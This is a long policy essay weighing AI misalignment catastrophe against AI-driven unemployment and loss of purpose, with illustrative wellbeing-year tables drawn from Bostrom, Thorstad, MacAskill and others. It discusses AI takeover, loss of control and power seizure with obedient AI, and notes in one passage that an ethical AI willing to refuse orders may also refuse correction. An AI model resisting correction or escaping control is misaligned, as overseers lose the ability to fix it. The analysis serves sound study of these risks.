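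Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a more recent figure for misalignment, 9% with pragmatic measures in place, but it covers any harm from about one million deaths upward. If one million people each lost 40 years of life at 7 points, the total loss would be 280 million wellbeing-years. At 9%, the expected loss would be 25 million, less than the loss from the short wave of unemployment. If the 9% referred to the death of every American, the expected loss would be 8.6 billion, four times the loss from the long wave. A funder who uses the percentage without its definition could therefore rank misalignment either above or below unemployment.

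Jones's 1% is therefore a useful cautious assumption. At 1%, catastrophe is 27 times as bad as the short wave, but the long wave is about twice as bad as catastrophe. At 5%, catastrophe ranks above both. Between these two estimates, the order depends on how long the unemployment lasts and how many people it affects, both of which a labour ministry can influence.

### Whose welfare counts

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about the ranking because they weigh people's interests differently. The table below compares the same long wave of unemployment with catastrophe under several moral views. The inputs are again illustrative.

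| Who counts | Wellbeing-years lost in the catastrophe | Break-even risk for the long wave |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now, with 40 years left | 95.2 billion | 2.2% |
| The same, with unemployed people's losses counted three times | 95.2 billion | 6.6% |
| Americans alive now, with 1,400 years left | 3.3 trillion | 0.06% |
| Americans alive now and one future generation of equal size | 286 billion | 0.7% |
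| Americans alive now and five more centuries of people | 1.3 trillion | 0.16% |
| 10 million billion future people worldwide | 5.6 million trillion | Far below one in a million |

#### People alive now

The figure of 1,400 years comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that an aligned superintelligence could cure ageing. People would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 without superintelligence.

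If people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it, launching it at once gives them more expected years than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. Above that level, (1 − risk) × 1,400 is less than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

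But the choice between now and never leaves out waiting while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. After a year the risk is 18%, so people have a 2-point better chance of surviving the launch. Meanwhile about 2.5% of them die of other causes, and four fifths of those would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, a year of research removes 5 points while the loss from waiting is only about 1.25, so the best delay is 9.4 years. At 5%, it's best to launch at once.

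Bostrom argues that a delay is most useful late in development. Once a system exists, researchers can test it and use it in safety work, so progress on safety should be unusually fast for a while. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful countries.

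The paper still gives reasons to fund safety research heavily. If alignment would give everyone 1,400 more years, a fatal failure would take 35 times as many years from each person as it would if they had 40 years left, and the break-even risk for the long wave falls from 2.2% to 0.06%. Faster safety research also lets people launch sooner at the same risk, which matters because on this view the main loss comes from delay. All of this depends on a cure for ageing, and on the assumption that a person's thousandth year is worth about as much as their fiftieth. In Bostrom's versions where later years count for less, the best delays are generally somewhat longer.

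In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which counting only their own life-years leaves out. Another pointed out that earlier generations reasoning this way would have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as one possible part of a fuller view, not as correct all things considered.

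The arithmetic also makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, because both give the same expected number of life-years. If the model justifies the gamble, it also justifies the killing. Most people would refuse the killing, which is a good reason not to treat 97% as a real limit.

#### The worst off

Some people give extra weight to those whose lives are going badly, which strengthens the case for putting economic disruption first. Counting each unemployed person's loss three times raises the break-even risk of catastrophe from 2.2% to 6.6%. Unemployment would then come first if the actual risk were 5%, but not if it were 10%.

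However, the unemployed may not be the worst off. Someone who falls from 7 points to 6.3 and lives to 80 has a better life than someone who dies in a catastrophe at 20. A planner who gives priority to the people with the worst lives overall would also have to give extra weight to the young victims, and the break-even risk could fall below 2.2%. Weighting by income would favour poor people in both cases.

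Bostrom argues that priority for the worst off favours launching superintelligence earlier. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait ten years for better odds. If life had little extra value after about 70, young people would have the most to lose from an early launch, and the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people may place little value on extra years only when those years bring illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would prevent.

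#### Future generations

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, introduces the debate with Parfit's comparison of two wars, which shows how much future people can matter. One war kills 99% of humanity and the other kills everyone. The second is only slightly worse for the people alive at the time, but it would also prevent every life that might have followed if some people had survived to rebuild.

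Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which Thorstad quotes, put the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10 million billion lives, even without space travel. Reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. On this scale, unemployment and almost every other problem become negligible.

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that such figures are far too high, for three reasons. They are often calculated as if people today could lower the risk in every future century, when most work lowers it only for a while. They tend to leave out other dangers, such as pandemics, which could end humanity even if AI does not. And they are based on the population growing to the largest number the Earth or space could support, although many projections show it shrinking.

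Safety work today is less valuable if the future will remain dangerous. Suppose humanity survives this century but then faces a 20% risk of extinction in each later one. It can expect to last about five more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 1% of 500 years, or five years. If the later risk were only 0.1% per century, humanity could expect 1,000 more centuries, and the same cut would add 1,000 years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who believe extinction risk is high therefore have less reason to call reducing it astronomically valuable. They could avoid this conclusion by assuming that the risk is high now but will fall sharply later, an assumption he considers questionable.

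Defenders of the large figures can fairly reply that even a 1% chance that later centuries will be safe triples the value of the cut, from five years to about 15. Aligned superintelligence might make those centuries safer by helping to prevent wars and counter new weapons. But anyone can produce a huge expected value by assigning a small probability to a large enough future, and there is no evidence on whether the probability should be 1% or 0.001%.

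This dispute matters less for ranking the three problems than one might expect from the size of the numbers. Even with only five more centuries and 340 million people, the break-even risk for the long wave would be 0.16%. Anyone who accepts even Jones's 1% risk would therefore rank catastrophe above the long wave, whether the future holds five centuries or a million. A person who gives future generations no weight would still have to consider the 95.2 billion wellbeing-years in the first row, which Thorstad's objections don't affect.

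Counting future generations can also make the other two problems more important, because a permanent loss grows with the number of people who live through it. A temporary wave of unemployment matters relatively less the longer the future is. If everyone who ever lives loses half a point out of seven because people never find a good replacement for work, the loss equals a 7.1% risk of extinction, however many future people there are. If people solve the problem after a century and humanity lasts five more centuries, the figure falls to about 1.2%. So the importance of purpose after work depends heavily on whether later generations could still recover it.

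## Decide whether alignment has to come first

A funder who ranks misalignment as the greatest danger still has to decide whether other work should wait until alignment is solved. Many people who expect superintelligence think that progress on jobs and purpose depends on solving alignment first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this the "all or nothing" view, in which people either fail to align AI and lose control of the future for good, or succeed and use AI to solve everything else. They reject it. The "all or nothing" view rests on several arguments, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

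### The arguments for alignment first

A misaligned superintelligence would make every other problem moot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put this bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, rather than companies to hurry up with alignment research, because they doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence in time.

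An aligned superintelligence might solve the other problems. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, suggests solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they couldn't before. He also expects people to find purpose in new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. The comparison is weak because workers then moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, whereas a superintelligence could do most of the new jobs too. His better point is that people care much more about other people than about machines, which might preserve some kinds of work.

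Nobody can undo an existential catastrophe. In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's task into three phases. People should first reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. They can then take as long as they need for a "long reflection" on which future would be best, and then bring it about. Ord thinks it wouldn't hurt to start reflecting now, but it isn't the most urgent task. He also thinks little would be lost by waiting on this timescale. In his book *The precipice*, he notes that whole galaxies drift out of humanity's reach every year, but that the relative loss is too slow to justify a rush.

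Attention is also scarce. Ord says that even people who care deeply about the distant future need to spend most of their attention on making sure there is one. A labour ministry with time for only one bill has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Ord's sequence gives less support to "alignment first" than it seems to, because existential security is much wider than alignment. One existential catastrophe he describes is a "world in chains", in which everyone lives under a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI could create one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think humans may even seize power before an AI takeover, since AI systems could take over more easily with help from people who already have some power.

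Existential security also requires lasting institutions, because small risks add up over time. If the risk started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. *What is existential security?* quotes passages from Ord's book saying that people can work on the immediate dangers and these longer-term safeguards in parallel. The argument from irreversibility also applies to a permanent concentration of wealth and power, but not to a rise in unemployment that ends after five years.

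The harm done by waiting also depends on whose time counts. Ten years is negligible in the lifetime of a galaxy, but it is about half of the 45-year-old claims handler's remaining working life.

Scarce attention also affects people differently. A minister has to choose between bills, but few labour economists could do useful alignment research if they dropped their own subject. Ord says that personal fit, or an unusually good opportunity, can multiply the value of someone's work by ten or more, which may change what they should work on. He favours a portfolio of causes weighted towards the most important ones. He gives the proceeds of his book to organisations that protect the long-term future, and donates from his own income to global health.

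### What a risk of catastrophe does to other work

If a misalignment catastrophe would make other work moot, that work loses expected value in proportion to the chance of the catastrophe. At a 10% chance, a jobs programme whose benefits would all be wiped out still keeps 90% of its expected value, so the risk is hardly a reason to cancel it.

The comparison also depends on how much alignment work would help, which this discount leaves out. Suppose a grant to a jobs programme would prevent 1% of the 2.1 billion wellbeing-years lost to the long wave of unemployment, or 21 million. Spent on alignment research, the same grant would lower the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 95.2 billion wellbeing-years. The table shows the expected benefit of each grant in millions of wellbeing-years, using invented figures for the grants' effects.

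| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share of value the jobs programme keeps | Jobs grant | Alignment grant that lowers p by 0.01 points | Alignment grant that lowers p by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18.9 | 9.5 | 95.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 10.5 | 9.5 | 95.2 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.05 | 9.5 | 95.2 |

If the alignment grant lowers p by 0.01 points, the jobs grant does twice as much good when p is 10% and slightly more when p is 50%. At 95%, the alignment grant does nine times as much good. If alignment research is ten times more effective, it does more good in every row, and would do so even without the discount. So the claim that other work would be moot justifies a near-exclusive focus on alignment only for very pessimistic people. Anyone else needs a separate reason to think alignment research achieves much more for the same money.

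Most published estimates are far below 95%. The median answer in the 2024 survey of AI researchers was no higher than 10%. Ord's figure is one in six for the coming century, which covers engineered pandemics and other dangers as well as AI. Even that risk would leave a jobs programme with 83% of its value, and estimates of what such a programme achieves are usually uncertain by much more than the 17% lost.

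The calculation also undervalues work that brings benefits early. A catastrophe in 2035 would not cancel the good that an unemployment benefit did in 2028. If half of a programme's benefits arrive before the danger does, then at a p of 95% the programme keeps 52.5% of its value rather than 5%.

Someone who puts p at 95% probably does so because alignment looks extremely hard, in which case a grant for alignment research may achieve very little. If the grant lowers p by only 0.001 points, it is worth 0.95 million wellbeing-years, slightly less than the jobs grant in the bottom row. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares advocate stopping development.

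However, *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely (I)*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that if survival is unlikely, the worlds in which people do survive will tend to be strange. Perhaps terrorists attacked the data centres, or civilisation collapsed before anyone built a superintelligence. Such worlds are hard to plan for, and a policy that helps in one may do harm in another. For example, moving power from AI companies to governments could be good if humanity survived because governments were unusually sensible, but bad if it survived because they blundered into a nuclear war that halted AI development. An unemployment insurance law written for an ordinary economy might then keep much less than 5% of its value at a p of 95%. At a p of 10%, most of the surviving worlds are ordinary, so the problem is small.

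### Survival multiplied by the value of the future

So far the comparison has treated the future after a successful alignment effort as roughly as good as the present. William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, drops that assumption. MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, uses a model with two factors:

Expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if humanity survives

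"Surviving" means avoiding extinction and other near-total losses this century, such as permanent disempowerment by AI. MacAskill calls the second factor "flourishing" and measures it as a share of the value of the best future that people could feasibly reach. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and the future would then have 10% of that value, figures that MacAskill describes as close to his own views. The expected value is 80% × 10%, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

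1. If people removed the whole risk of catastrophe, the expected value would be 100% × 10%, or 10%. The gain is 2 points.
2. If they instead made sure that any surviving future was the best one, it would be 80% × 100%, or 80%. The gain is 72 points.

The shortfall in flourishing is therefore 36 times as large as the shortfall in survival. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe. Nobody expects to close either gap completely, but Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) shows that the ratio is also 36 for closing one hundredth of each gap. Adding one percentage point to flourishing, however, would do 8 times as much good as adding one to survival.

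The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. The first three rows below use estimates from Forethought's work, and the last two are less favourable to its case.

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from reaching the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
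| 50% | 90% | 45 points | 5 points | 0.1 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.5 |

As the table shows, the factor that starts lower always has the larger gap. A pessimist who gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving should worry more about survival, even if the surviving futures would be poor. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* acknowledges that the argument also fails if a near-best future is likely once humanity survives. Many supporters of "alignment first" believe such a future is likely, because they expect an aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems.

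MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection. A company can fund alignment research on its own, whereas rules on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space need legislation and often treaties. Forethought estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel out. The whole ranking depends on these numbers, which Forethought itself says are guesses. New fields also take years to build, and superintelligence might arrive first. Forethought replies that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when there were hardly any organisations to fund, and that early research and new institutions made it tractable. MacAskill concludes only that the two kinds of work are comparable in priority.

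The chance of survival and the value of the future may also be correlated. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If somebody's safety work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The future they saved then has an expected value of only 1.9%, rather than the average of 10%, so their work did about a fifth of the good it seemed to do. The example is invented, and Forethought admits that the correlation could run the other way, but it weakens the idea that people can secure survival now and count on a good future afterwards.

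In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader objected that the model seems to treat every surviving future as better than none. Forethought does assume that the future is good on average. If survival would probably lead to a totalitarian world, and that world would be worse than extinction, then raising the chance of survival would do harm. This is a problem for the model, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to work only on survival.

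The figure of 36 is much less useful than it looks for choosing between alignment, jobs and purpose, because MacAskill measures the future against the best that people could ever achieve. He thinks that on this scale, today's world may differ very little from a common-sense utopia without today's worst flaws. Full employment and a strong sense of purpose might therefore count for very little. He recommends work on concentrated power, the values of AI systems, the rights of digital beings and decisions about space. Of these, only concentrated power overlaps much with economic disruption.

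The answer changes on a scale closer to ordinary life. The earlier comparison put the loss of purpose at half a point out of seven, which leaves the future at 93% of its possible value. If the chance of surviving is 90%, removing the risk of catastrophe gains 9.3 percentage points, while restoring purpose gains 6.4. Catastrophe is then the larger problem, but not by enough to make purpose negligible.

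### What counts as solving alignment

Whether an aligned superintelligence would lead to a good future depends on whose aims it pursues. Altman defines alignment as getting AI systems to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their long-term preferences. But the feed does what the company running it wants, so it can be perfectly aligned with that company.

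Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a more careful definition in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* People have solved alignment when they have built superintelligent agents, have not lost control, and can safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities. People don't have to use those abilities well. If they could cure cancer with the AI and decide not to, they have still solved alignment, and so has a totalitarian regime that uses the AI mainly for bad ends. The solution doesn't have to last either, so a loss of control could follow some years later. Carlsmith also doesn't count voluntarily handing power to AI as a loss of control, so a society could solve alignment and still drift into gradual disempowerment.

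Suppose the insurer that closed its claims office gets a perfectly obedient superintelligence. The directors ask it to cut costs and it does, but nobody asks what will happen to the claims handlers. The government has a copy too. One minister asks it to design a decent basic income, and another asks which towns the government can neglect without losing the next election. The AI is aligned in all three cases. Obedience removes the danger that AI acts against everyone's wishes, but the town's future still depends on who gives the orders.

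An AI that acts ethically might instead refuse to help the second minister and warn the directors about the effect of their cuts. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill describes a range from AI as obedient as a hammer to AI with goals entirely of its own. He favours something in between. This AI would have "prosocial drives" and would, for example, ask users to consider the consequences for others, but it would not promote a particular moral view.

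Ethical AI has its own dangers because someone has to choose the ethics, and at present a handful of AI companies do. If they choose badly, an AI willing to refuse orders may also refuse correction. Ethical AI wouldn't solve the other problems by itself either. It might still respect the insurer's legal right to close an office, and it couldn't vote a basic income through parliament. Still, only ethical AI gives much support to the claim that the problems of jobs and purpose will resolve themselves. With obedient AI, the claim also depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

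Some safety researchers answer that the choice of values has to come second, because nobody can give an AI any values without knowing how to align it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that giving an AI values depends on alignment, but not that choosing them is less important. They give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be before it refuses? Lawyers and philosophers can work on that question while engineers work on alignment. It needs an answer by the time the first superintelligence is ready, because the developers will have to give it one.

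### Help from an AI that only obeys

People who want alignment first can accept most of these objections and still defend their order by arguing that an obedient superintelligence doesn't have to care about unemployment or purpose, as long as it makes the people who do care much better at dealing with them. Carlsmith calls this kind of help "transition benefits", which include making the next generation of AI safe, improving cooperation between governments, and advising on difficult decisions, including ethical ones. A ministry with such help might compare thousands of designs for a basic income in an afternoon, and much of what its economists could work out today would be obsolete. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly accept that if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand now does good mainly in the years before that happens.

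Carlsmith thinks this help matters so much that there is a case for aiming at an earlier milestone, safe help from AI systems short of superintelligence. "Alignment first" would then be a more modest demand, because other problems would have to wait only until AI systems were safe and capable enough to help with them, rather than until alignment was solved for good.

Wealth would also help. If superintelligence made an economy many times richer, the AI's operators could support everyone with a small share of their gains, so even fairly selfish operators might agree to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that countries should prefer a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain to an 80% chance of all of it.

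This is a good reply to anyone who wants detailed plans now for life after work. It is much less convincing about power, because the AI's help goes to whoever controls it. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power in very few hands, so that fewer developers are in a position to make a fatal mistake. He doesn't think the view is insane, but he opposes it, partly because people who rise to absolute power tend to be dangerous and partly because nobody around them dares to disagree. Putting safety first in this way could leave Altman's second step, wide access to superintelligence, to a few people who could refuse it. Working on alignment first makes more sense if several accountable governments or companies will control the AI, and if people can still solve the remaining problems by the time its help arrives.

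## Decide which problems can wait for help from advanced AI

Some problems will be easier to solve once advanced AI can help, but by then it may be too late to solve others. MacAskill and Moorhouse devote a section of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to telling them apart. They accept that waiting often makes sense, and give drug discovery as an example. Suppose a laboratory finds two promising drug candidates a year by hand, and from 2031 an AI system will find 200 a year. Five years of work by hand would produce ten candidates, and the AI system would find as many in its first three weeks.

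They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late. They still want a few people to become experts now, in case these technologies affect other problems.

### When waiting fails

Waiting for AI's help fails if the problem arrives first. For example, AI might be able to disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to protect it. A small group might also use a moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and a later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power because the same group would control it. Sometimes people can postpone the problem until help is available. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes beyond the solar system for now, so that superintelligence can help people decide how to govern space before anyone settles it.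 A government could similarly delay job losses by requiring a year's notice before large layoffs.

Even when a problem arrives late, the best chance to deal with it may come early, because first decisions set precedents. Countries are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

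Institutions and people also change slowly, and AI may not speed them up much. A treaty can take years to negotiate, elections follow a fixed schedule, and officials who have never studied AI can't catch up in a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At that pace, more than fifty years' worth of technological change would happen while a ministry spent five years setting up a benefits programme.

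People can also lose the chance to make a fair bargain once they know who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything. The average share is the same, but the first fifth is worth much more to a country than the last.

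Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose superintelligence multiplies the world's resources by 100, and a country that has 20% of them today can either keep that share or gamble on getting everything. Keeping its share makes it 100 times as rich. Winning the gamble makes it 500 times as rich, and losing leaves it as rich as it is now, which is a generous assumption. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same value, so keeping the share is worth 6.6 doublings. Winning is worth 9.0 and losing is worth 0, so a gamble with a 20% chance of winning is worth 1.8.

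With these figures, the country would prefer the gamble once it thought its chance of winning was above 74%, because 74% of 9.0 is about 6.6. It would then demand a larger share, and a country certain of winning would have no selfish reason to share. The opportunity to agree therefore starts to shrink well before the race ends.

The example is weak because a leader who wants to dominate a rival may not value power in this way, and because the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard, though they think AI could help. They apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over the government, but people who come to expect that power for themselves will resist any limits on it.

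Early work can also change what help people get from AI, and when. Researchers can collect data that lets developers train a useful ability sooner, and governments can change the purchasing and privacy rules that stop officials from using the best models. Decisions made now may affect whether the public or only a few company leaders have access to superintelligent advice, and whether the AI refuses to help a politician who only wants to stay in power.

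### The test applied to jobs, wealth and free time

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about concentrated wealth but don't apply their test to particular economic policies. We applied their conditions to six measures, and the verdicts in the table are ours.

| Measure | Can it wait? | What to start now | What to leave until AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income support | No | The law, the payment system and a rule for when payments begin | Final amounts and fine details |
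| Tax on capital | No | National laws and agreements between countries | Exact rates and ways of valuing assets |
| Ownership of AI wealth | No, and it is the most urgent | Public stakes and voting rights | How to invest and spend the proceeds |
| Retraining | Mostly | Short courses that pay off quickly; AI training for officials | Large programmes for the jobs of the 2030s |
| Schooling | Partly | Changes that are useful with or without paid work | A complete new curriculum |
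| Habits of leisure | Mostly | Small trials | National programmes |

Income support can't wait, because people may need it before AI can help and because the work is slow. Even if an AI drafted the law quickly, parliament would still have to pass it, and the ministry would have to find everyone who qualifies and test the payments. The ministry doesn't have to pay anyone more while unemployment is 4.0%, but it could propose a law that starts extra payments automatically once unemployment reaches a set level. If the disruption comes only in the 2040s, the ministry will have done some of the work too early, but that is a small loss compared with having nothing ready in 2032.

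A tax on capital can't wait because the people who would pay it are likely to gain influence. If AI does most of the work, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, and taxes on wages will bring in less. Governments will then need to tax those owners when doing so is hardest. In California, 52% of voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth in November 2026, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, which only another public vote can undo. Opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by ten to one.

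Money may not be the only reason California voters rejected the tax. The governor also opposed it, and there was reason to doubt its revenue. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford study of billionaires who had already left the state, putting about $540 billion, or 30% of its billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. The study concluded that the tax might raise $30 billion instead of the $100 billion its supporters expected. The Nobel Prize-winning economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported it anyway. Voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. So the chance to tax wealth has narrowed in one state and for one kind of tax. Since owners can easily move to another state, early work would do more good at the national level or in agreements between countries.

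Ownership of AI wealth is the most urgent of the six because founders and investors are settling it now. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its seven co-founders own about 10% of the company. They also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, while a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A government that bought ordinary shares would therefore get part of the profits but no control, so buying them might ease worries about poverty but not about concentrated power.

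In October, before the listing, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a fund that could make donations, pay people directly and help workers affected by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that its co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company's promise depended on stockholder approval, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Such transfers are probably easier to arrange early. Once pension funds and small investors have paid the full market price, a transfer to the public would cost them money, so they would have reason to oppose it.

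Altman has proposed that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI each give the American government a 5% stake. The logic resembles that of the bargain between the United States and China. None of the six can be sure of winning, and if one of them did, the public would already own part of it. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the stakes at about $800 billion. They calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares every year and the price rose by 10% a year, it would receive $1.4 trillion over ten years. This is about $410 a year for each American, far too little for a basic income. Hill and Menke would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns help fund the national budget. Acting early also carries a risk, because the government will lose public money if it buys AI shares and they collapse, though the risk is much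 smaller if it receives them free.

Retraining is more like the search for drugs. Nobody knows which jobs will remain in 2035, and most courses take months, so a ministry loses little by waiting to plan courses for those jobs. But a course that gets the former claims handler into work next year is worth paying for now, because she benefits before AI can replace the course or the job. Training for officials can't wait either, since they will have to make decisions about AI throughout the transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

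Schooling is the hardest of the six to judge. A child who starts school at five in 2027 will leave at eighteen in 2040, and can't repeat those years if the curriculum turns out to be wrong. That is a reason to start changing the curriculum early, but nobody knows what it should prepare her for. Under such uncertainty, MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that would do good in many possible futures. Schools could teach more of what is useful whether or not people have jobs, such as judging evidence or playing an instrument, and leave a complete redesign until later.

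Leisure habits can mostly wait because mistakes are easy to correct. Someone who joins a choir and dislikes it can try a football club the next month, and nobody gains lasting power by taking up an activity before others do. Small trials still make sense because a good club can take years to build. This doesn't apply to purpose as a whole, which depends on how people fare after they stop working.

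### How much value early work keeps

Suppose there is a chance d that people would solve a problem later, with AI's help, even if nobody worked on it now. Early work then keeps a share 1 − d of its value, because with probability d the later solution would have done the same good.

Early work on a problem loses value if a catastrophe happens or if the problem would have been solved later anyway. If p is the chance of catastrophe and d is the chance of a later solution in a world that avoids it, the share of value that remains is (1 − p) × (1 − d). The jobs grant in the earlier example would save 21 million wellbeing-years before any discount. With p at 10%, that falls to 18.9 million if d is zero, 9.5 million if d is 50%, and 1.9 million if d is 90%. The less effective of the two alignment grants was worth 9.5 million, so the jobs grant is the better choice only if d is below about 50%. A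 fair comparison also has to discount alignment research for the chance of a later solution, since future AI might do some of that work too.

For a later solution to work, someone must be able to design it, the people in charge must want it, and it must still be possible to carry out. A superintelligence could presumably design an excellent tax system, but that alone doesn't justify setting d close to 100%. The table gives invented figures for two of the measures. Each chance assumes that the conditions to its left hold.

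| Measure | AI can design a solution | People in charge want it | It is not too late | d | Share of value early work keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | 95% | 50% | 60% | 29% | 71% |
| Retraining | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% | 23% |

AI is equally capable in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from politics and timing. Making the AI perfect at tax design would only raise d for the capital tax from 29% to 30%.

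Like the discount for p, the factor 1 − d understates the value of work that does good early. Suppose a third of the harm from a long wave of unemployment comes before AI can solve the problem. Early work keeps its full value for that third of the harm and a share 1 − d of its value for the rest. At a d of 90%, it keeps 40% of its value instead of 10%. This favours income support, which can help early, over a plan for schools in 2045.

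Some early work is valuable because it raises d. The world would lose 2.1 billion wellbeing-years to the long wave of unemployment, so if all the harm came after AI could help, raising d by one percentage point would save 21 million before the discount for p. At a d of 50%, the jobs grant would save half as much. A rule that gives every government access to the best models might therefore reduce the harm from unemployment more than another study of it would, and it would help with other problems too. But nobody has measured d for any of these problems, and it would be easy to choose a value that justifies what one already wanted to do.

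### If nobody can align a superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse's test is about help from an aligned superintelligence, which nobody has shown that people can build. The discount for p already accounts for the objection that a takeover by misaligned AI would make all other preparation pointless.

The objection is even more damaging to deferral. If nobody can align a superintelligence, the help people are waiting for will never come. Either developers build a misaligned one, or people stop them in time and must handle economic disruption with only weaker AI. In the second case, d is much lower, and early work on income support and taxes keeps more of its value.

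### Dickens's case against relying on research

Even if a problem can't wait, early work on it may fail. Dickens (2025) argues in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* that if AI transforms the world within ten years, research will not solve the problems that remain after alignment. He gives an incomplete list of these problems: misuse, getting AI to take account of animals, the welfare of AI systems, extreme suffering caused by conflict, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, malevolent actors and moral error.

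Dickens thinks researchers on these problems can't tell how much progress they are making or how much work is left. He writes that some similar problems in philosophy have seen very little progress in 300 years. Failure on any one of the eight could also be catastrophic, while most research deals with only one. If each had an independent 90% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all eight would be only 43%. The chances probably aren't independent, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success on one challenge to make success on others more likely, for example because better collective reasoning would help with all of them.

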